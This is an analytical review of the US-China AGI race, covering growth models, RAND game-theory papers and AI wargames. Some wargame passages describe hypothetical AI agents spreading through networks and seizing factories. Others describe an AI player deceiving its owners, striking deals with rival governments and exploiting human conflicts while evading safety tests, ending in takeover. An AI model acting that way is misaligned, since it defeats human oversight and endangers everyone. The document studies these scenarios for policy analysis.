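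Many economists expect far less growth. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will add under 2% to American output over a decade. *GATE*'s results don't refute his estimate, because the model assumes that AI can eventually do every task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It leaves open how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will matter, how valuable superhuman abilities would be and how quickly automation could happen.

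Neither growth model includes the United States or China. Korinek and Suh describe one economy with one typical household. In *GATE*, a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions for the world, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out strategic behaviour, as well as wages and prices. The models can suggest how large the gains might be, but not how much of them would go to a rival, which a government in a race also wants to know.

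### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that if one country came to produce nearly all the world's output, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He warns that the essay is "speculative and tentative".

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of output don't change. Davidson thinks growth after AGI could instead keep accelerating, because a country could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. A country further along this path would always grow faster than one behind it.

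A footnote in the newsletter edition of the essay gives an example in which one economy is 50% larger than another. At 3% growth, the smaller one needs 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, with the leader still 14 years ahead, until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as large as the follower's, or over 99% of the two combined. The leader's only advantage is its head start, but the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader in those 14 years.

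A country that grows faster than the rest of the world can also gain share of world output even if its growth never accelerates. In the calculation below, the leader starts with 25% of world output, about the American share. In the top row, it grows 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, while everyone else grows 3%.

| Leader's growth | Everyone else's growth | Leader's share after 10 years | After 20 years |
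|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3% | 56% | 83% |
| 8% | 3% | 35% | 46% |
| 18% | 13% | 34% | 44% |
| 18% for five years, then the same as everyone else's | 3% for five years, then the same as the leader's | 40% | 40% |

In the top row, the leader grows at 18% a year and everyone else at 3%, so the leader's output relative to theirs rises by about 14.6% a year (1.18 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.146). The leader passes half of world output after eight years. In the second row, a bottleneck such as a shortage of electricity or chips holds the leader's growth to 8%, and it takes 23 years to pass half. In the third row, the leader still grows at 18%, but the others buy or copy enough of its technology to grow at 13%. The leader's share is about the same as in the second row, but the world is much richer. In the last row, the leader's growth advantage ends after five years, so it keeps a larger share than it started with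 but never reaches half of world output.

Davidson considers several such obstacles. One is that countries that trade with each other grow as a group, so the United States, with 25% of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc that had the other 75%. It would need more than half, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks it might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold and everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would have nearly three quarters of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But Britain is a single precedent, and other countries eventually copied its machines.

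No country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept such a setback if growth were fast enough to make it up quickly, or might separate its economy from others gradually. Some countries would also be hurt more than others. In an October 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

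The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Followers can buy and reverse-engineer what the leader has to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers would be outside the leading country, so its AI companies could make far more money by selling their services abroad. American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading, but that nobody knows whether it would. Davidson thinks the most likely version of this scenario is that the United States and its allies together extend today's export controls on AI chips.

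One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the essay agreed that companies would sell abroad but doubted that this would help followers much. Even if AI made the leader's economy grow 100 times as fast, human engineers elsewhere would not copy its products 100 times as fast. This objection is fair if followers have only human engineers, but much weaker if they have AI only a few months behind the leader's.

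A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming new resources, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. The race for AGI and the race for industry might also have different winners. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race for AGI but win the one for industry.

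Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of the argument. This is a large omission, because a rival that expected to become economically irrelevant would have strong reason to interfere. A vast economy also doesn't guarantee domination. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a country with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

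### A two-by-two game

Whatever the prize is worth, each government has to decide what to do without controlling the other. The simplest model gives each one two choices: hold to a careful pace, or accelerate. Call the prize for getting ahead V, and suppose the country that falls behind loses the same amount. If one country accelerates, both also bear a cost r from the added danger. If both do, neither gets ahead and each loses R. The payoffs to one of the two countries are:

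| | Rival holds | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −V − r |
| **Accelerate** | V − r | −R |

With r fixed at 4 and R at 6, the first case is a large prize, V = 10. If its rival holds, a country gets 6 by accelerating and 0 by holding. If its rival accelerates, the country gets −6 by accelerating and −14 by holding. Accelerating is better either way, so both countries do it and each gets −6, although each could have had 0 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold is not very credible, since each side would gain by breaking it.

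With V = 3, accelerating while the rival holds gives a payoff of −1, so a country that trusts its rival to hold prefers to hold too. If the rival accelerates, holding gives −7 and accelerating gives −6, so a country that distrusts its rival accelerates. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer the equilibrium in which they both hold, but each needs some assurance that the other will hold. At V = 3, holding has the higher expected payoff only if a government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold. At V = 3.5, that threshold rises to 75%.

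With V = 1, holding is better than accelerating whatever the rival does. Holding yields 0 rather than −3 if the rival holds, and −5 rather than −6 if the rival accelerates. Neither government therefore needs a treaty or any trust in the other to choose to hold.

With these costs, the game changes at V = 2 and again at V = 4. A diplomat who values the prize at 3 and a general who values it at 10 would recommend opposite policies, and both would be reasoning correctly. The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise divided in much the same way.

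### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe what they call a "mathematically neutral" version of this choice for policymakers. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A, and the other country gets B, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

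Say A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. Two careful countries can each expect 70, the average of 100 and 40. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. This is worth 18, which is 30% of the 60-point difference between first and second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10, because 18 is more than c, and a coordination game if c is 25. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

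The rule makes clear what each side of the argument needs to show. Someone who expects followers to copy AGI within months thinks B is close to A, so winning is worth little. Someone who expects AGI to bring lasting dominance thinks the gap between A and B is enormous. A third person might agree that the prize is large but think extra speed hardly improves the odds of winning it, which puts x close to 50%. Davidson's uncertainty about how technology spreads therefore also makes it uncertain which game Washington and Beijing are playing.

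The model's assumptions partly determine its result. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the other might as well accelerate too and improve its odds. Holding is therefore never the better choice against a rival that accelerates, which rules out the case in which each country would hold without trusting the other to do the same. The result would be different if a race between two countries were much more dangerous than one country accelerating alone.

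In the two-by-two game, for instance, if r stays at 4 but R rises to 12 and V is set at 7, a country does better by accelerating when its rival holds and by holding when its rival accelerates. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to convince the other that it won't back down. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, but they say the game would change if acceleration by both countries raised the danger.

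They list many limitations. A country might do better by going second. Rushing might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. America and China might face different payoffs, or see the same payoffs differently, and China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building it first. The model also leaves out companies and assumes that AGI will arrive.

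### When the game lasts more than one round

Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, both earn something from ordinary AI progress. Each could agree to stay careful as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if it catches the other cheating.

Whether a country gains by cheating can depend on how likely AGI is to arrive in each round. In this example, the numbers are the ones that gave a prisoner's dilemma (a gain of 18 and a loss of 10), and ordinary progress is worth the same at any pace. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is 10%, cheating gives a country better odds for one round only, which is worth 10% of 18, or 1.8. Both countries then accelerate, so the cheat is certain to bear the full loss of 10, which outweighs the gain. If the chance were 60%,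 cheating would be worth 10.8, slightly more than the loss.

A round effectively lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice and respond. Cooperation can survive in this model if that delay is short compared with the time left before AGI, and it becomes difficult if takeoff is fast or cheating is easy to hide. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification. If both countries know which round will be the last, the agreement fails anyway. Each would cheat in the final round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

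A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), reaches a gloomier result. It models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in a single round, each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root extends the model with repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

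The two papers therefore disagree about repetition. One likely reason is that the threat of later punishment deters a country only if it expects its victim to be able to retaliate. A wonder weapon could take that ability away, and then the prospect of future rounds would be a reason to strike early.

The two-by-two game can illustrate the temptation to attack. With V = 10, a country that holds while its rival accelerates loses 14. If its leaders think there is a 60% chance of this, they expect to lose 8.4, so an attack on the rival's data centres looks worthwhile if they would lose only 8 by launching it. At a 50% chance, they expect to lose 7, so the attack doesn't look worthwhile.

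Experts dispute the payoffs that would go into such a calculation. Fearon thinks AGI would not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. If he is right, AGI would not provide the wonder weapon that matters most. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

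Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, AI that its developers cannot control, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation, but the two-by-two game shows that cooperation isn't guaranteed. If V stays at 10 while r rises to 11 and R to 13, a country loses by accelerating against a rival that holds, so mutual restraint is stable. But if the rival accelerates, the country loses 21 by holding and only 13 by accelerating, so a mutual race is stable too. Greater danger therefore gives both countries a reason to cooperate, but each still has to trust the other to hold.

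### What the numbers leave out

None of these papers measures what AGI would be worth to the United States or China. Nobody has observed the quantities that A, B, c and V stand for, and the growth models cannot provide values for them. Korinek and Suh's results alone range from 2% to 18% growth a year, depending on how hard the hardest tasks are. Even a reliable estimate of future output would leave out military power, prestige and the fear of domination, which a government might care about more.

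A game's outcome also depends on what leaders believe, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming first strike by AGI could lead a country to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both governments assess the benefits and risks identically.

Suppose the prize in the two-by-two game is 3 and both governments know it. They can both hold. But if Washington wrongly thought that Beijing put the prize at 10, it would expect China to accelerate whatever the United States did, and its own best reply would be to accelerate too. China would see this and do the same. They would end up in a race that both knew wasn't worth running. Inspectors could help by showing Washington that China was holding, but only if they did so before Washington had to choose.

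## How is a wargame about an AI race run?

Players in a wargame about an AI race can argue about what each government can do and what each outcome is worth, which an economist modeling the race would decide in advance. They can also try things the designer never thought of. But the designer still decides how advanced AI is when play begins, who plays China and whether the AI can act on its own. During play, the facilitator may have to decide within minutes whether a plan to steal a rival's model would work.

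Designers have made these choices very differently. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players sit on one American committee and advise the president about a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, governments and companies compete. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts late in the race, when AI can already replace programmers. Breakwater, another RAND game, has two players, who act as rival AI powers.

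### RAND's two-hour committee meeting

Two Moonshots is one of several scenarios that RAND runs in the same format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one official's post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. In some runs of other scenarios, players drop the roles and draw on their own experience.

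The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies a change, politics, technology and foreign relations are much as they are today. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss their goals and consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. They then make a recommendation to the president.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible. The players have to consider whether to threaten a foreign state with military force and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

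The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

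RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the game needs no adjudicator to decide whether the first turn's advice would have worked. If one group recommends shutting down half the internet and another recommends waiting, both hear in the second turn that the agents have spread.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare notes from several runs. They look for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", the players thought someone should have written beforehand. Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop mainly through crises, so they want to learn what officials would lack in one.

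The exercise needs no preparation and takes only two hours, so it is easy to run with many different groups. But nobody gets to say much. Even if the briefings took no time, 12 players would have only ten minutes each across both turns. A player might have time to object to a military strike, but not to work through how China's leaders would respond.

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now says only that there have been "hundreds" of runs, on many subjects. The 52 runs that Girven counted by October 2025 took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. Each scenario was run fewer than six times on average.

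Some scenarios have been run many more times. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and starts a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to get similar weapons. Including six runs of Two Moonshots and four of Robot Insurgency, RAND's reports on these five scenarios cover 46 runs. Only Two Moonshots is mainly about a race with China to build AGI.

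RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency's scenario and suggested courses of action as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible if the aim is to draw out ideas, but it makes the four runs harder to compare, because differences in the players' advice could come partly from differences in the options RAND gave them.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the players sit around a table covered with cards and dice and act as government leaders and company executives. They form two government teams and two company teams, which in one game were the United States, China, the American company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent.

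In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' game, each team gets two policy actions a turn and can also make secret moves. A technology tree shows which AI technologies a team needs before it can develop more advanced ones, and the game tracks each team's powers. The facilitator decides the results of the teams' actions.

In one version of the rules, those powers are hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A team can win by holding one of them three points above the next highest team's for a full turn, or by safely developing a "transformative" technology. That technology could be AGI, or a large collection of specialised AI services that together can do the same work. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures. A team that is far behind therefore still has something to bargain with, since it may be able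 to help prevent a disaster or cause one.

In an invented example of a turn, China has a cyber power of 5, the United States has 3 and each company has 2. China's players discuss and choose two policy actions. They announce a subsidy for chip factories and secretly tell the facilitator that they want to steal research from Alphabet.

The American players know only about the subsidy. They offer China talks on safety standards and spend money on new power stations. Alphabet assigns its researchers to the next technology in the tree and does nothing about security.

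The facilitator now decides how likely the theft is to work. Alphabet's weak security helps China, but the American government might notice the attack. The facilitator settles on a 50% chance, so China needs a 4 or higher on a six-sided die, and rolls a 5. The facilitator gives China the research and raises its cyber power to 6. The facilitator then tells everyone what happened that turn, mentioning a break-in at Alphabet but not who was behind it.

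China is now three points ahead of the United States in cyber power and will win if it stays there for a full turn. The American players have to decide whether to keep negotiating, strengthen their defences or retaliate against a country they can't be sure is guilty.

A roll of 3 would have left China with nothing. If the facilitator had thought Alphabet's ordinary security was good and required a 6, the chance of success would have been 17% instead of 50%. Someone who read only that China took the lead in this turn wouldn't know how much China's strategy, the facilitator's ruling and the die each contributed.

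Dice don't necessarily decide the whole game. In one game, an experienced player in charge of China put large resources into secret moves from the start. The rolls went badly in the first two rounds, but China still built a powerful cyber advantage because the rules gave recurring benefits for early investment even when the rolls failed. A designer who thinks failed cyber operations mostly waste money would write a different rule, and the same plan might then do badly.

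After the games, the organisers can use report forms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also had a specialist in drawing out expert judgement lead a structured interview to collect the lessons three senior facilitators had taken from 43 games. The interview covers far more play than one group could describe, but the evidence comes largely from the people who made the rulings.

### The AI Futures exercise

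The AI Futures Project says its exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists. They start in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when China already has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the American superhuman coder.

The players' choices determine how the game unfolds. In most runs, someone builds superintelligence before the end. Some governments do little and let the leading company take over, while others try to take charge of it. There are always cyberattacks. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. One participant plays the AI systems, which follow human intentions in some runs and are misaligned in others.

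This gives the facilitator a lot to do. In a comment on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, someone who had played an AI Futures game and a similar, shorter game said they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to people's creative strategies. In both games, the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings. The participant remembered the AI Futures game taking more than six hours, but thought they might have learned about as much from the other, which lasted an hour and a half.

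A long list of possible actions is therefore less useful if the facilitator can't work out their effects. Suppose a player proposes cutting power to a rival's data centres, and the facilitator has never thought about backup generators. The players' conclusions about whether such an attack works may then depend on what the facilitator happened to know.

Three of the designs compare as follows.

| | Day After AGI | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
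|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10 to 16 people on one committee | Two government teams and two company teams | 8 to 14 people in different roles |
| Length | Two hours, in two turns | Several rounds | Four hours, sometimes longer |
| Starting point | A crisis 12 to 18 months from now | Before anyone has transformative AI | April 2027, with a superhuman coder and stolen weights |
| Who plays China | Nobody; the scenario describes what China does | A team | A participant |
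| Who or what plays the AI | The scenario | The technology tree and safety rules | A participant |
| How results are decided | RAND writes the next turn in advance | Rules, dice and the facilitator's rulings | The facilitator's judgement |
| What is recorded | Notes on key issues, capabilities and playbooks | Report forms and facilitators' recollections | Lessons for the team's own forecasting |

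Breakwater is closest in form to the game theorists' models, because two rivals face each other directly. With only two players, nobody can play a company that defies its own government or an ally that refuses to help. Either player could raise such a problem, but would have little reason to if it weakened their own position.

### The starting point

A game can't test its assumptions about what happened before it begins. In the AI Futures exercise, these include the theft of the model and the American government's failure to step in before AI automated programming. They reflect the AI Futures Project's forecasts that early intervention is unlikely and that no AGI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future.

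The results also apply only to a world that has reached the game's starting point, where an American company already has a superhuman coder and China has a copy. Suppose that 80% of runs ended in superintelligence, and that a forecaster thought the real world had a 25% chance of ever reaching that starting point. Even if the game were perfectly accurate from then on, the forecaster should put the chance of reaching superintelligence by this route at only 20% (0.25 × 0.8).

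RAND's exercises also start with a crisis, but their more important assumption is that the players' world is otherwise the same as today's. This makes the exercise easy to join and helps reveal what the government lacks now. But if AI agents became capable enough to take over factories, there would probably have been smaller incidents first, and governments might have responded to them. So a group that complains about having no response plan has found a gap in today's preparations, but that gap might be closed before such a crisis came.

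Intelligence Rising begins earlier and leaves more decisions to the players. Teams can decide whether to race, what to research and when to start spying, so a game can produce a crisis that its designers never wrote. The technology tree still limits what can happen. If it leads to transformative AI after a fixed series of steps, the players can't discover that a step is impossible or that there is a shortcut.

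If a game starts early, the facilitator also has to make more rulings before the players reach the decisions a sponsor may care about most. If each ruling had a 90% chance of matching what would really happen, there would be a 73% chance that the first three all matched, but only a 35% chance that the first ten did. A game about how to respond to the theft of a superhuman coder may therefore work better if it starts with the theft, as the AI Futures exercise does, though a game about how to prevent the theft has to start earlier.

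### Whether China is a live team

In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw that it would be very hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its close cooperation.

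The exercise could reveal this conflict, but it couldn't show whether cooperation would work, because nobody in the room could respond on Beijing's behalf. A Chinese team might have refused to share information about its networks, or asked for an end to export controls on chips in return. It might have agreed and then used the access to spy. It might also have suspected that the rogue AI was an American weapon and that the offer of help was a trick.

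The same limit applies to Two Moonshots, where some players favoured an understanding with China. They could explain why they wanted one, but no one could reject their terms on China's behalf. A player could draft an agreement that every American at the table liked but that Chinese officials would reject at their first meeting.

A live China team can react in ways the designers didn't expect. It also allows each side's fears to increase the other's. The Americans may tighten security because they expect an attack, and the Chinese may take this as a sign that the Americans are hiding a breakthrough. If China's moves are scripted, there are no Chinese players to misread what the Americans do. But the people playing China may misjudge how its leaders would react, and an exercise can't correct that mistake by itself.

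RAND's script makes groups easier to compare. Every group that plays the same version gets the same news, so analysts can ask why two groups gave different advice. With live teams, groups soon end up in different situations. If the Americans strike China's data centres in one game and sign a treaty in another, and the China players behave differently, it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

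A designer could combine the two by giving several pairs of live teams the same opening crisis and recording their first decisions before their games diverge. That would allow a fair comparison of the opening moves but wouldn't help much with later ones, when an agreement would have to survive suspicion and cheating.

Companies raise a similar problem, because a game without company teams might make it look as though Washington and Beijing could stop a race simply by agreeing to. In Two Moonshots, a company's request for government support arrives as news, so the company can't threaten to move abroad or reject the government's conditions. In Intelligence Rising, companies have their own teams and can do things their governments dislike.

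### Whether the AI may be misaligned

Neither turn of Two Moonshots includes an AI escaping human control. Some players still worried about this in the runs that Predd and colleagues describe, but nothing in the game can prove them right or wrong, and players who dismiss the danger never have to deal with it.

In Robot Insurgency, the danger from rogue AI agents is certain by the second turn. RAND emphasised loss of control because the harm could be very large, even though it is unclear how it would come about. Players can learn what they would need to fight rogue AI agents, but the exercise does not cover how likely such agents are or whether slower development would have prevented them.

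The first turn is more informative about how people act when they don't know whether they are facing a state or a rogue AI. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, and suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They would have had much less reason to do this if RAND had named the culprit at the start.

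Nobody plays the AI in Robot Insurgency, so it can't adapt to what the players do. In the AI Futures exercise, a participant plays the AI and can have it deceive its owners, offer a deal to a rival government or wait for a better moment to act. If the other players don't know whether the AI is on their side, they have to decide how far to trust its advice while their rivals may be relying on advice from their own AI.

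Open play of this kind can produce problems that weren't in the briefing. In one game with an AI player, a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company. It then mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Copies of the AI with different prompts often came into conflict.

Later in the same game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because its new chips made up a larger share of what was left. As a hypothetical example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, one month's production is 3% of the total. If an attack destroys 80 units, the same production is 15% of the remaining 20. The game is not evidence that such strikes are likely, but a planner could check their effect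 on Taiwan's importance with real production figures.

A person is still a poor substitute for a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of a model, each working much faster than a human, while in the wargame one person plays the AI and has an afternoon to think. A human victory in the game is therefore little reassurance that people could defeat a real superintelligence. If the AI player wins through a clever plot, it may have worked only because the other players were tired or the facilitator liked it.

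Under the rules of at least one version of Intelligence Rising, an unsafe transformative technology makes everyone lose. Teams can find out whether they would cut back on safety under pressure. But the designers decide how much safety is enough, and that choice can determine whether racing makes sense.

Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 points and the loser gets 0, but both teams lose 100 if there is a disaster. If both teams are careful, there is no risk of disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 points. If only one team cuts back on safety, its chance of winning rises to 80%, provided there is no disaster. When the designers set the risk of disaster at 10%, that team can expect 62 points (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100), so it gains by cutting back. When they set the risk at 25%, it can expect only 35, so it does better to stay careful. Skilled players could learn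 to race in one version of the game and hold back in the other without learning anything about how dangerous real AI is.

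## What do the exercises conclude about first-mover advantage?

None of these exercises measured how long a lead in AI would last. RAND's players gave advice while disagreeing about whether a lead mattered. In Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, teams could use a lead against each other, but the rules and the facilitator largely determined how much it helped. The results are better evidence of how governments might act if they thought coming first would be decisive than of whether it would be.

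### Aggressive advice in RAND's games

Players in Two Moonshots who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted the government to respond so quickly that it would have had to bypass its normal procedures. According to Predd and colleagues, players' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The players debated how China could threaten the United States if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether such a lead would last and what whoever held it would gain in the long run.

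The players drew the link between belief and advice. But neither turn showed whether a lead would last, and the exercise ended when they gave their advice, so those who had overestimated the advantage never found out.

The link also doesn't prove that the belief caused the advice. RAND didn't assign beliefs to the players, and someone who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more willing to accept that coming first would be decisive. Designers could test this by telling half the groups that China could copy an American system within six months and the other half that it would need five years. If the second half gave more aggressive advice, the belief would probably be the reason, though the experiment wouldn't show which estimate was right.

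In Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, players favoured acquiring or disrupting the rival's system. Either choice makes sense only if the system is worth having and its owner can't fully protect it. The scenario stipulated that the rival had the system, and the courses of action RAND prepared may have encouraged these choices.

### Theft and force in Intelligence Rising

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, facilitators often saw teams reach the most advanced AI at about the same time. Theft of secrets was common, and the trailing side often used force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Taken at face value, this suggests that a lead is hard to keep.

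The design probably makes ties more likely. Every team climbs the same technology tree, so no team can pull ahead by finding a route the others don't know about. Dividing the game into turns can also hide a lead. If a turn represents a year, a team that would finish in February finishes in the same turn as a rival that would finish in October.

Many players chose to steal, which is informative. But a facilitator who thinks AI companies are badly defended will give theft better odds of success, so their games will tend to have short leads.

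We can learn more about behaviour from the use of force, although the victory conditions encourage it. In at least one version of the rules, a team wins outright by safely developing transformative AI. A team that is about to lose has nothing to lose by attacking, so even a 20% chance of stopping the leader is worth taking. A real government that came second would still govern its country, and a failed attack could leave it worse off. If it valued winning at 100, second place at 40 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if it thought the chance of success was above 40%. Real governments may be more cautious than the players were, especially if they expect to get the technology later anyway.

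The facilitators also concluded that disruptions to the semiconductor supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the world less stable. The rules and the facilitator's judgement mostly determine how much a shortage slows a team. The instability depends more on the players, who all tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power, and so had reason to react badly when someone cut off their supply.

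A company's lead didn't automatically belong to its government either. American technology companies and American leaders often disagreed about using AI in autonomous weapons, and settled their disagreements by bargaining over policy or resources. A game with a single American team would have left out these disagreements and made an American lead look easier to use.

### When the AI wins the race

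Most runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise end with superintelligence, a likely outcome given its late starting point. A few end in a world war caused by the players' actions.

The project has also run variants with unusually cautious governments. In one, similar to Plan A in *AI 2040*, the American government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily.

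In another, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and capable one. It considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, while the AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. This time the AIs won easily.

China's main difficulty was its weak bargaining position. If China rejects a pause proposed by the United States, the United States can carry on and probably win the race at some risk of losing control, so China will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. China couldn't make the same threat because it had less computing power and less influence abroad. It could do better on safety and put everything into catching up, but that didn't persuade the American government or the leading company, which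 weren't worried about an AI takeover. Economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

The American lead was therefore valuable before anyone had built superintelligence, because the United States could use it to control the terms of an agreement. The lead didn't protect the United States from the AI, which was persuasive and used conflicts between people to advance its own goals. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided.

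The designers chose to make China short of computing power and to start the game only about nine months before superintelligence. Brazil's refusal and the failure of the safety tests happened during play. The AI's skill at persuasion is harder to classify either way, because it depended on what the participants were willing to accept. One participant doubted that real AI would be as persuasive.

These two games don't establish that only Washington can arrange a pause, because they differed in more than which government was cautious. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively in the second. If a different China player had pressed for a deal in the first hour, the result might have been different.

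Scenario writers have even more control than facilitators over who benefits. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues present eight futures "designed to demonstrate" that the outcome depends heavily on how centralised AGI development is. They chose both the degree of centralisation and its consequences, so the futures illustrate their argument but do not test it.

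### What the players' beliefs are evidence of

Finding that players in a game believe AGI would bring lasting dominance gives no reason to think that it would or wouldn't. Players who had read the arguments for lasting dominance would often believe them, and would do so just as often if the advantage would actually disappear within a year, because they could not watch what happened to a country that got AGI first. Running the game with 60 groups instead of six would measure more precisely how common the belief is, but it would still not show whether the belief is true.

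The players' beliefs are more useful for predicting what governments might do, since some real leaders seem to share them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Officials who reason in a crisis as the aggressive players in Two Moonshots did may make similar choices, even if the first-mover advantage doesn't exist.

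Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race that would itself endanger the United States. Mazarr adds that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

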